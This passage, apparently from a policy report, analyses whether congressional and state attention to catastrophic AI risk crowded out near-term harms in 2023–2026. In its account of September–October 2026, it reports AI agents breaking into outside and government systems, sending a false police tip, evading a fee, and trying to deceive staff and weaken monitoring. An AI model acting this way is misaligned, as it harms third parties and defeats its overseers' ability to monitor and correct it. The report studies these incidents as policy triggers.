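American politics is another likely cause. Kyle made his announcement days after an AI summit in Paris at which the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised excessive caution about AI. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's message was very similar to Vance's. The Trump administration was hostile to government work on bias and to what it regarded as censorship, so a British agency that wanted access to American models had reason to avoid both subjects. No public document proves that this was the motive, but it does explain why the government singled out bias and free speech, whereas fear of extinction would not.

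The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, gave a third explanation, saying that it had focused on security "from the start". Kyle insisted that its work "won't change". If they were right, the announcement mainly withdrew a promise to work on bias and ended little actual work.

Hogarth's account is also consistent with a less direct kind of displacement, since the early emphasis on catastrophe could have made bias easy to drop even if growth and American politics determined the timing. Sunak's government built the institute around the most capable models and recruited people who could test them for dangerous abilities, so it would have had few staff ready to defend its work on bias when ministers wanted to cut something. But without the alarm about catastrophe there might have been no institute, and the money would not necessarily have gone to work on discrimination. The summit is therefore good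 evidence that catastrophic risk displaced near-term harms from a particular programme, while the change in the institute's remit is much weaker evidence of displacement.

### A House roundtable in April 2026

Present harms and extinction come up together more easily when members of Congress can ask about whatever they like. On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and companies that use the technology. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal for AI to use someone's likeness in pornographic images. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering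 our own destruction".

Several members were also alarmed about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had limited to selected customers because it appeared able to break into banks and government agencies. That fear involves both present harms and catastrophic risk, since bank robbery is a familiar harm and an attack on many institutions at once could be a catastrophe. Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank that Omaar represented at Schumer's forum, told members that he did not think AI would kill people but wanted the government to provide serious funding for safety research.

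In this session, a question about destruction did not keep members from asking about deepfakes. But this was only one meeting, and members were airing worries without having to choose a bill. We also can't tell from the account what they would have asked if they had not been thinking about extinction.

### A study that could settle it

To test whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, researchers would need to compare how lawmakers spend their time with how they would have spent it if nobody had raised catastrophic risk. An experiment in American state legislatures could provide that comparison, which the warnings of 2023 cannot because they reached every legislature at once.

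Researchers would first pair committees with similar subjects, workloads and party control. In each pair, they would randomly choose one committee to receive a series of briefings on catastrophic AI risk. The other would receive briefings of the same length on something unrelated, such as water pipes, so that both spent the same time being briefed. Schiff and Schiff's email experiment randomized individual members, but whole committees are better for this study because displacement happens when a chair replaces one hearing with another, which affects every member.

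The main data would be transcripts of hearings and committee votes from one full session before the briefings and one after. Coders who did not know which committees had received which briefings would time each exchange and mark it as being about near-term harms, catastrophic risk, both or neither. They would also record which bills got a vote and how the time spent on other subjects changed. Staff calendars would be useful, if offices agreed to share them, because much of the competition is for aides' time.

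Let $N$ be the average hours a committee spends on near-term AI harms, with $T$ for the committees briefed on catastrophe, $C$ for the comparison committees, and 1 and 2 for the sessions before and after. The estimated effect is

$$D = (N^T_2 - N^T_1) - (N^C_2 - N^C_1).$$

Suppose the briefed committees went from 20 hours to 26 while the comparison committees went from 20 to 30. Then $D$ is −4, which means that the briefings cost near-term harms four hours even though the briefed committees spent more time on them than before. The competing hypotheses predict different patterns relative to the comparison committees:

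| Hypothesis | Hours on catastrophic risk | Hours on near-term harms | Hours on subjects other than AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk displaces near-term harms | Rise | Fall | Little change |
| The two are independent | Rise | No change | Fall |
| Each draws attention to the other | Rise | Rise | Fall |

If the briefings did not increase the hours spent on catastrophic risk, the experiment would not test any of the three. Researchers should also avoid adjusting for the total time spent on AI, because the briefings may increase that total. Holding it constant would mean that any hours gained by one concern had to be lost by the other, much as in Zhu's arithmetic.

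Any displacement of near-term harms should be greatest in legislatures with the shortest sessions. The Texas legislature, for example, normally meets for 140 days every two years, whereas California's meets for most of the year. If hours spent on near-term harms fell in Texas and similar legislatures but not in California, the critics would be right only about legislatures with short sessions. Fewer hours might not mean fewer laws, because a committee could cut a hearing on a deepfake bill and still pass the bill.

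The researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, say a tenth of the time committees spend on near-term harms. With perhaps a hundred pairs of committees and widely varying schedules, the estimate could be too imprecise to rule out a loss of that size. In that case, "no significant effect" would not settle the dispute, and the researchers would need to repeat the experiment over several sessions.

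## How sudden events and warnings open a chance to legislate

Committee chairs plan many of their hearings well ahead, but an oil spill or a scandal can bring a neglected subject to the top of the agenda within days. People who have been waiting with a bill then have a short time to get it passed.

### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon explained how this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which he based on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the US government. He described three streams of activity that run largely independently of each other:

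- problems: a bad condition becomes a problem once people think the government should do something about it, perhaps because of new statistics, complaints about an existing programme or a sudden event;
- proposals: specialists in agencies, congressional offices, universities and interest groups draft ideas and revise them for years, and an idea tends to survive if it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on it;
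- politics: elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups make officials more or less willing to act, however bad the problem is.

A policy window is a short period when a law can pass because a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. A crisis or an election usually opens it. There is seldom time to write a good bill from scratch, so policy entrepreneurs who already have one have an advantage, even if they wrote it for another problem. The window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when an attempt fails and they don't want to spend more time on it, or when the event drops out of the news.

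Kingdon also noticed that success on one subject can spread to similar ones. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, people who wanted to deregulate trucking could point to the precedent and call on many of the same supporters, and Congress passed a trucking law in 1980. If AI works the same way, a law on one AI risk would make laws on the others more likely, as people who reject the distraction claim expect.

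The model is hard to test, because after any bill fails, people can conclude that political will was missing. It is more useful as a checklist for finding what a failed effort lacked.

### Birkland on focusing events

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm is concentrated on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. The groups that normally dominate the subject therefore have no time to prepare an account that makes the event look minor.

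Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that disasters could increase congressional attention, but the results depended on which groups were organised to use that attention. Scientists and engineers formed a community around earthquakes and arrived with proposals, but there was much less of a community around hurricanes. Environmental groups were organised around oil spills. Congress had been arguing about liability for spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

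### Victims, incidents and warnings

Three kinds of trigger have put AI in front of lawmakers, and they fit Birkland's definition to different degrees.

Sexual deepfakes and suicides after chatbot use have identifiable victims. A victim or a parent can testify, and most listeners can see who is to blame and roughly how to remedy the harm. Each case is much smaller than a disaster such as an oil spill, so pressure on lawmakers tends to build case by case, but laws have followed on both subjects.

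The intrusions by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are closer to a classic focusing event. They were sudden and unusual, and they suggested that more capable agents could do far more damage. But unlike an oil spill, which people can see from the shore, an AI incident often becomes public when the company discloses it, so the company has time to prepare its explanation. The main victim, Hugging Face, was also a technology company, which attracts less sympathy than a bereaved family.

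A warning, even a sudden one, is not a focusing event in Birkland's sense because it is about something that has not happened. Lawmakers can judge only the argument and the person making it, and they can reject the warning by doubting that person. A break-in that the company has admitted is much harder to dismiss. Warnings and incidents arrived together in September 2026, so their effects are difficult to separate.

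### The warnings of September 2026

People inside the industry had been issuing warnings all summer. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic called in early June for developers to slow or suspend their work, and in late July Sam Altman of OpenAI said they might have to slow down voluntarily. Around the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

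The alarm in Congress began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

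Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes Coxon's argument in more detail. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they faced, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

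Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years. Hubinger's figure was a personal judgement, as Toby Ord's had been, and it covered a longer period than Coxon's "end of the decade". But because Hubinger was responsible for the work, his public agreement made it harder for critics to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled or badly informed departing employee.

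Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used a recent incident to support the warning in his essay of 12 September. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes his two main reasons for slowing down: AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the July attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

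*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes what the companies did next. Amodei promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without making similar commitments. Four AI chatbot subscribers then filed a proposed class action, arguing that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

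More incidents came to light during these weeks. The day after Coxon's post, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a Claude model reaching real outside systems. OpenAI's agents had got into US and Australian government websites. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists further disclosures that Anthropic's agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department site, sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, and evaded a fee for voter data in Georgia. OpenAI reported that agents working on internal coding tasks had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring. Some of these cases did little damage, and the Georgia data were already public. But together they made it harder for lawmakers to treat the July attack as an isolated accident.

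### Four days before the recess

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats and a few Republicans, called for urgent action within days of Coxon's post. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. House Democrats met privately to discuss it, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing with experts.

Some of the proposals were ready. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill that would require developers to build a "kill switch", a way for a person to shut down an AI system. *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (Faegre Drinker, 2026), a law firm briefing dated the day of Coxon's post, describes the bill as a response to hacks by rogue models, so the incidents had led to a bill before his warning spread. Committees had also approved 11 AI bills over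 the summer, including one that would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

Other proposals were newer. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce their bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sources told Semafor that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, in large part because of Coxon's resignation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, had more control over what came to a vote than almost anyone else. But the talks were reported on 10 September, two days after the post, and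 a bill of that kind takes longer than that to write.

Members wanted different things. Moran, who was sponsoring the kill-switch bill, also wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking, while Sanders wanted the most advanced work to stop. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce another kill-switch bill, and Josh Hawley also had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the bills to advance.

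Time was the more immediate obstacle. When Solender wrote on 11 September, the House had four days of work left before a six-week recess and the November elections. The speaker, Mike Johnson, used some of that time for a bill on data centres, which the House passed overwhelmingly, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). The bill would make state regulators consider requiring data centres to absorb the cost of the electricity they use, but a regulator could still reject the requirement. The same outlet's *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called the only measure that could plausibly pass before the elections "relatively toothless".

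Even that bill failed in the Senate. National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026) reported that Democrats blocked it, calling it little more than political messaging. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In the last weeks before the elections, the Senate thus stopped bills on both a near-term harm and catastrophic risk, and in each case the other party opposed them. Neither concern took up floor time that could have produced a law on the other.

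Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". His Republican colleague Rick Scott doubted that even that would be enough, since Congress had failed to pass a budget. Both remarks appear in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), which also cites the quick action by Congress and the president in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. In both crises, the damage was visible and growing, and the White House wanted a law.

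### Trump's response

In September 2026 the White House did not want legislation on AI risk. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, framing AI as a race with that country. He grouped fears about AI with objections to data centres, although the two have different remedies. A resident who objects to a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on rogue agents.

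His dismissal mattered partly because Republican leaders in the House had largely deferred to him on AI. It also made supporting a safety bill look disloyal to the president, about seven weeks before an election in which Republican members needed his voters.

Trump still responded to the pressure. On 29 September he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord committing the companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their security incidents.

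In Kingdon's model, the accord might have been a first step that Congress could later make compulsory, but it might also have helped close the policy window by letting officials say they had dealt with the problem. The subpoenas are harder to dismiss as a gesture, because a company has to answer them, but they enforce existing consumer law and create no safety standard for AI.

### The midterms and the plans for 2027

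Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined AI and data centres, the result doesn't separate voters who were thinking about extinction from those thinking about their electricity bills.

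The evidence from local contests is specifically about data centres. A *Newsweek* analysis cited in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) found that data centres featured in 41 ballot measures in ten states, and that the lawmakers who had done the most to support them were the most likely to lose their seats. Republicans lost heavily overall, so party may explain part of that pattern. Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, concluded that voters had taken a stand against the technology industry, data centres and monopoly power. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* (2026), she warned that both parties had a long record of giving in to the industry.

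Other polls found broad support for regulation but did not show what kind people wanted. A Reuters poll in October found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new rules. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans favoured safety guardrails and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A person who supports "guardrails" may be thinking of a child's chatbot, a bank's lending software or a machine that escapes control, so a committee choosing between bills learns little from figures like 91%.

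Three days after the elections, Reuters reported that Democrats planned to introduce AI bills in January, mainly to protect consumers from electricity costs caused by data centres, require independent tests of advanced AI systems, and clarify when companies are liable for harm (carried by Claims Journal as *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats have since re-elected as their leader, named electricity costs as one of his priorities. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts representative, planned bills on testing and liability.

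The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses and children's use of chatbots as well as on electricity bills. Neither jobs nor children are among the three aims that Reuters named. Newsweek, however, lists the well-being of minors among the aims of bills already before Congress. A liability law could help the family of a child harmed by a chatbot, but it would do much less for someone whose employer has lawfully replaced them with software. There may be no obvious bill to address job losses, even though jobs did best in the American message test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

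The veto and the filibuster will limit what the new Democratic majority can pass. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need at most 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, assuming none of their own members defected. Ending a filibuster would take only four Republican senators, but the president, who has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules, could then veto the bill. Ed Mills, an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats might attach AI rules to routine bills that must pass each year, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

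Control of the committees brings more immediate powers, including the power to compel testimony. The website Tech Policy Press keeps a tracker of the investigations that lawmakers have promised, Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). It sorts their statements into ten subjects:

- AI companies and policy;
- Nvidia and chips;
- data centres;
- surveillance and immigration enforcement;
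- science and government technology;
- ties between the White House and industry;
- Elon Musk, SpaceX and Starlink;
- platforms, privacy and elections;
- the Federal Communications Commission and media;
- broad plans for oversight.

An investigation into rogue agents would probably fall under the first heading, which also covers any other complaint about an AI company. No heading is reserved for children, jobs or discrimination. The list is a rough guide to the range of subjects, because a category can contain anything from one passing remark to 20 detailed plans, and a promised investigation takes no committee time until someone schedules a hearing.

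When the tracker was updated on 24 November, its five most recent entries were all about Nvidia. In late October, *The New York Times* had reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was close to a former executive of one of the company's large customers, and that US officials considered this person a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and was reinstated 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Members of both parties wanted an investigation and stricter export controls, which they could add to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on advanced chips 18 days after the first report.

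The scandal fits Kingdon's model better than Coxon's warning did. Officials already had an old proposal for stricter controls on chips, and members of both parties wanted to address the problem. The scandal also competed with both near-term and catastrophic AI concerns for the same investigators and news coverage. In November, advocates worried about biased hiring and those worried about rogue agents had more reason to complain about Nvidia than about each other.

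Some members of Congress were still paying attention to catastrophic risk in early December. Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, were starting a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that can recruit supporters but cannot approve a bill. Several members were also promoting a special committee on AI. Thomas Massie, a departing Kentucky Republican, doubted that these efforts would achieve much, because he thought technology companies wrote their own rules and paid for politicians' campaigns.

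### How 2026 differed from 2023

The risk of extinction from AI has alarmed Congress twice in just over three years. The circumstances differed, but neither alarm had led to a broad law by early December 2026.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | ChatGPT, then the pause letter and the extinction statement | Break-ins by AI agents, then Coxon's resignation |
| Messengers | Well-known scientists and company executives | Current and former employees, then chief executives |
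| Ready proposals | Few bills on the largest models; mostly outlines and commissions | A kill-switch bill, an audit bill and others already through committee |
| Rival issues | The removal of the House speaker, spending bills | The midterms, electricity costs, the Iran conflict, government funding, Nvidia |
| President | Biden signed an order with some binding duties | Trump called the danger a hoax, then signed a voluntary accord |
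| Result | Closed forums and a roadmap, but no broad law | Company pauses, subpoenas and plans for 2027, but no broad law |

In 2023 senators were interested and the president was willing to act, but few bills would have placed duties on developers of the most capable models. Three years later lawmakers had more bills but lacked time and the support of the president and Republican leaders. A crowded autumn agenda left them even less time. i2Coalition's *Internet Infrastructure Policy Brief* (2026) reported that before its summer break the House had passed a budget resolution with $95 billion for the conflict with Iran and a stopgap measure to fund the government until 4 December. The Senate still had work to do on such measures.

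The messengers had also changed, and an employee who gives up equity to issue a warning has less apparent self-interest than an executive. Coxon's post also followed a real attack, and participants in Engagious's focus groups that summer had found the Hugging Face story more persuasive than warnings from executives. These differences plausibly help explain why the reaction in 2026 was so fast, but an approaching election probably contributed too, since candidates wanted something to say.

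The politics will change on 3 January, when the new Congress meets. By then Coxon's post will be almost four months old, and interest should be fading if it follows Downs's cycle. Further incidents could keep attention on the problem, as those disclosed in October did. If Democrats have to wait for another shock before Trump will sign anything, the bills they prepare in the meantime may determine what it leads to.

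### Whether attention to near-term harms fell

News coverage offers some support for the distraction claim. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) opened their *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* with a trial over accusations that Meta had harmed children on social media. A month later, the debate over slowing advanced AI had taken the top place. But the states and Meta had settled by 26 August, so the trial story would probably have faded even without Coxon. The choice of lead story also reflects editors' judgement of the news, which can differ from what committees are doing.

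Deepfake legislation had stalled before the September warnings. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate on 13 January 2026 but had still not passed the House when Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it in August. Klobuchar's bill on deceptive AI in elections had not advanced beyond introduction by then. The warnings did not start these delays, but they could still have drawn attention away from deepfakes. Klobuchar took part in talks on a safety bill, and the hours she and her staff spent on catastrophic risk were not available for election deepfakes. Whether she cut back on that work is unknown.

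California is sometimes a better place than Congress to look for displacement, because its legislature passes far more technology bills. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, seven on data centres and, on the last day of the month, 13 more on AI, including one that stops employers from leaving firings to AI alone. These signings are weaker evidence against displacement than they appear, because legislators had already voted on the bills when Coxon posted his warning. The regular session had ended on 31 August, so the signings show only that the alarm did not stop Newsom from approving bills that had already passed.

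Washington's proposals in October are more relevant, though more limited, evidence. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on one Wednesday, a House Democrat released a draft law to help people harmed by AI sue its developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" risks. Two offices in different chambers could easily do this at once. The proposals would compete only later, if both needed a vote in the same crowded week. The one House vote that the September alarm might have affected was on electricity costs, a near-term harm.

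A count of hearings by subject would help more than any of these examples. But the House was away for most of the period between the warnings and the elections, so hearings on every subject, including deepfakes, would have fallen. A fair comparison would therefore need each subject's share of all hearings as well as the counts. It would also have to separate the near-term harms, because electricity costs gained so much attention in 2026 that the total for near-term harms could rise even if attention to discrimination fell.

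Discrimination is the harm whose displacement from lawmakers' agenda would be easiest to miss. It has no heading in the tracker and is not among the three aims that Reuters listed. Yet Democrats are about to control both chambers, and they raised it much more often than Republicans in the 2023 hearings. Extinction and electricity bills may have pushed it down the list, or it may already have been low in August. Neither the tracker, which covers plans for the next Congress, nor a list of bills planned after the election can show which happened.

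## Where each concern became law

Colorado's governor signed a law against algorithmic discrimination on 17 May 2024, two days after the Senate working group published a roadmap that barely mentioned the subject. Colorado's legislature has its own committees and schedule, so the Senate's crowded calendar did not affect the bill. Congress, the 50 states, federal agencies, courts and the EU all have some authority over AI, so a concern that fails to become law in one venue can still become law in another.

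Having more venues helps advocates less, because their own time is also limited. A group with three lobbyists has to choose which of the 50 state capitals to work in. But if a civil rights group goes to Denver and a group worried about catastrophe goes to Sacramento, they no longer compete for a hearing before the same committee.

### How Congress divides AI among its committees

Congress also contains many venues. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) includes a guide for staff, updated in May 2026, that lists 15 committees with responsibility for some part of AI, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. By its account, committees had advanced several different measures on catastrophic risk:

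- Senate Homeland Security approved a bill that would make developers test for, and guard against, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats.
- House Foreign Affairs approved one that would let the president require export licences for AI systems that could help build weapons of mass destruction or evade human oversight.
- Senate Armed Services put a requirement for human action before any use of nuclear weapons into the annual defence bill.
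- Senate Commerce and House Science each approved a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute, or a body like it, a basis in law.

No committee had to drop one of these concerns to take up another. But nobody is responsible for the whole subject, and the two chambers divide it differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, answers to the Banking committee in the Senate and to Foreign Affairs in the House. Elizabeth Warren, the Banking committee's senior Democrat, and other members therefore used a Banking hearing in June 2026 to ask for a committee vote on a bipartisan bill to keep advanced chips out of China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Senators who had spent years on AI in the Commerce Committee had no vote at that stage.

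The guide leaves out the committees on labour and education, which handle job loss and discrimination at work. The Future of Life Institute campaigns mainly on the dangers of advanced AI, so the omission probably reflects its priorities. Still, a new aide who relied on the guide could conclude that no committee was responsible for AI at work.

A committee can also advance one concern and set back the other in a single meeting. Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances* describes a session in the summer of 2024 at which senators approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the AI Safety Institute in law. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill. The committee also adopted an amendment from Ted Cruz that would have required the president to forbid federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". Cruz objected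 to the equity guidance itself, and the committee would not have needed to cut it to make room for testing, so support for testing does not seem to have displaced fairness. The bill never became law.

In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force released a report that favored leaving AI to each industry's existing regulators. CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) lists "sectoral" regulation and an incremental approach among its principles. This approach suits discrimination in lending, because banks already have regulators, but it is poorly suited to loss of control over AI, because a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector. The 273-page report used the word "catastrophic" once, in a footnote, according to the Center for AI Policy's *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety*.

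House Democrats tried to bring the committees together a year later. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Representative Lofgren's office, describes a party commission that would meet throughout 2026. Its leaders included the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees, the two House committees with the strongest claims to jurisdiction over AI. A party commission can settle disputes over who drafts a bill, but it cannot subpoena companies or approve legislation.

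### Proposals for a select committee

After the warnings of September 2026, several senators asked for a committee devoted to AI. A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, often temporarily. A joint committee has members from both chambers.

After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Senate's two party leaders. He asked for a select committee from the start of the next Congress, with bipartisan leadership, subpoena power and instructions to recommend legislation. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, summarises his argument that Congress can prepare for both the benefits and the dangers of AI before experts agree on the probabilities. He quoted the warning of a 10% chance of extinction, but he also wanted hearings on workers, children, privacy, civil rights, elections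 and energy.

Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar proposal on 29 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After the midterms the idea became part of the contest to lead Senate Democrats. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He raised young people's job prospects, energy bills, farmers' water and catastrophic incidents within a page. He suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves without human control.

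Van Hollen preferred a joint committee because he thought AI concerned every standing committee in the Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's former in-house think tank.

The most urgent argument came from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that a joint select committee is the best chance of action on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. The center considers the threat serious and pressing enough for Congress to act decisively. A bill that has to go through four committees may come too late if the danger could grow within months.

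Committee chairs have a reason to resist a new committee with real powers, since it would take some of theirs. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been preparing an AI agenda for months with the incoming chairs, which is an alternative to a new committee. Hickenlooper wrote that his version would "complement" the existing committees, and Van Hollen promised to strengthen their oversight as well. Senate Democrats were still debating the quickest way to regulate when the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) appeared on 20 November. They later chose Schumer, which probably helps the chairs.

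Two earlier committees show what the dispute over powers can lead to. In 2007 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, proposed a select committee on climate change. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, compared such committees to "feathers on a fish", and Pelosi agreed that it would not write legislation. It held hearings for four years, but the climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came out of Energy and Commerce. In 2011 Congress gave far more power to a joint committee on the budget deficit, whose proposals would get a vote in both chambers without amendments or a filibuster. Its 12 members could not agree on any proposals. An AI committee with those powers would solve the shortage of floor time, but its members would still have to agree on a law.

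A select committee could also make the two sets of AI concerns compete more. Gallego's letter names about ten subjects. If the committee held 40 hearings a year and divided them equally, each subject would get about four, and an extra hearing on rogue agents would mean one fewer on another subject. If standing committees kept holding their own AI hearings, these 40 would add to the total. If they left AI to the new committee, as busy chairs might, hearings on children and civil rights would depend on its chair's priorities. The committee that the Center for American Progress wants would have automated research as its first priority.

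Whether the committee meets in public also matters. In June 2023, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected to Schumer's closed forums. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls the closed meetings a consequential mistake and asks the next leader not to repeat it. Public hearings would also let outsiders check how the committee divided its time.

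### Choosing a venue outside Congress

People worried about catastrophe can reach most of the industry through one California law, because only a few companies build the most capable models and most of them have their headquarters or many of their staff there. Discrimination is harder to address through one state's law because the employers, landlords and lenders who use automated decisions are everywhere. A Colorado law protects only people in Colorado, and advocates have to start again in the next state, though they can reuse the text.

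Sexual deepfakes required both state and federal law. States can prosecute the person who makes an image, but Section 230's liability shield makes it hard for them to force a website to take it down. Congress can directly require websites to remove such images.

Agencies can address some AI harms without a new law. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, which the Center for American Progress wrote with Governing for Impact, covers the powers that federal agencies already have to protect consumers, workers and families from AI. In a 2023 submission to the White House, the Center for American Progress quoted Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." That December, without taking up any legislature's time, the commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years because its system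 had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

Agencies are an unreliable venue, however, because a new president can change their priorities. In April 2025 Trump told them to stop giving priority to cases of unintended discrimination (disparate impact), which include most discrimination by algorithms. People worried about extinction already had a problem with agencies, since none has clear authority over a model merely because it might escape control.

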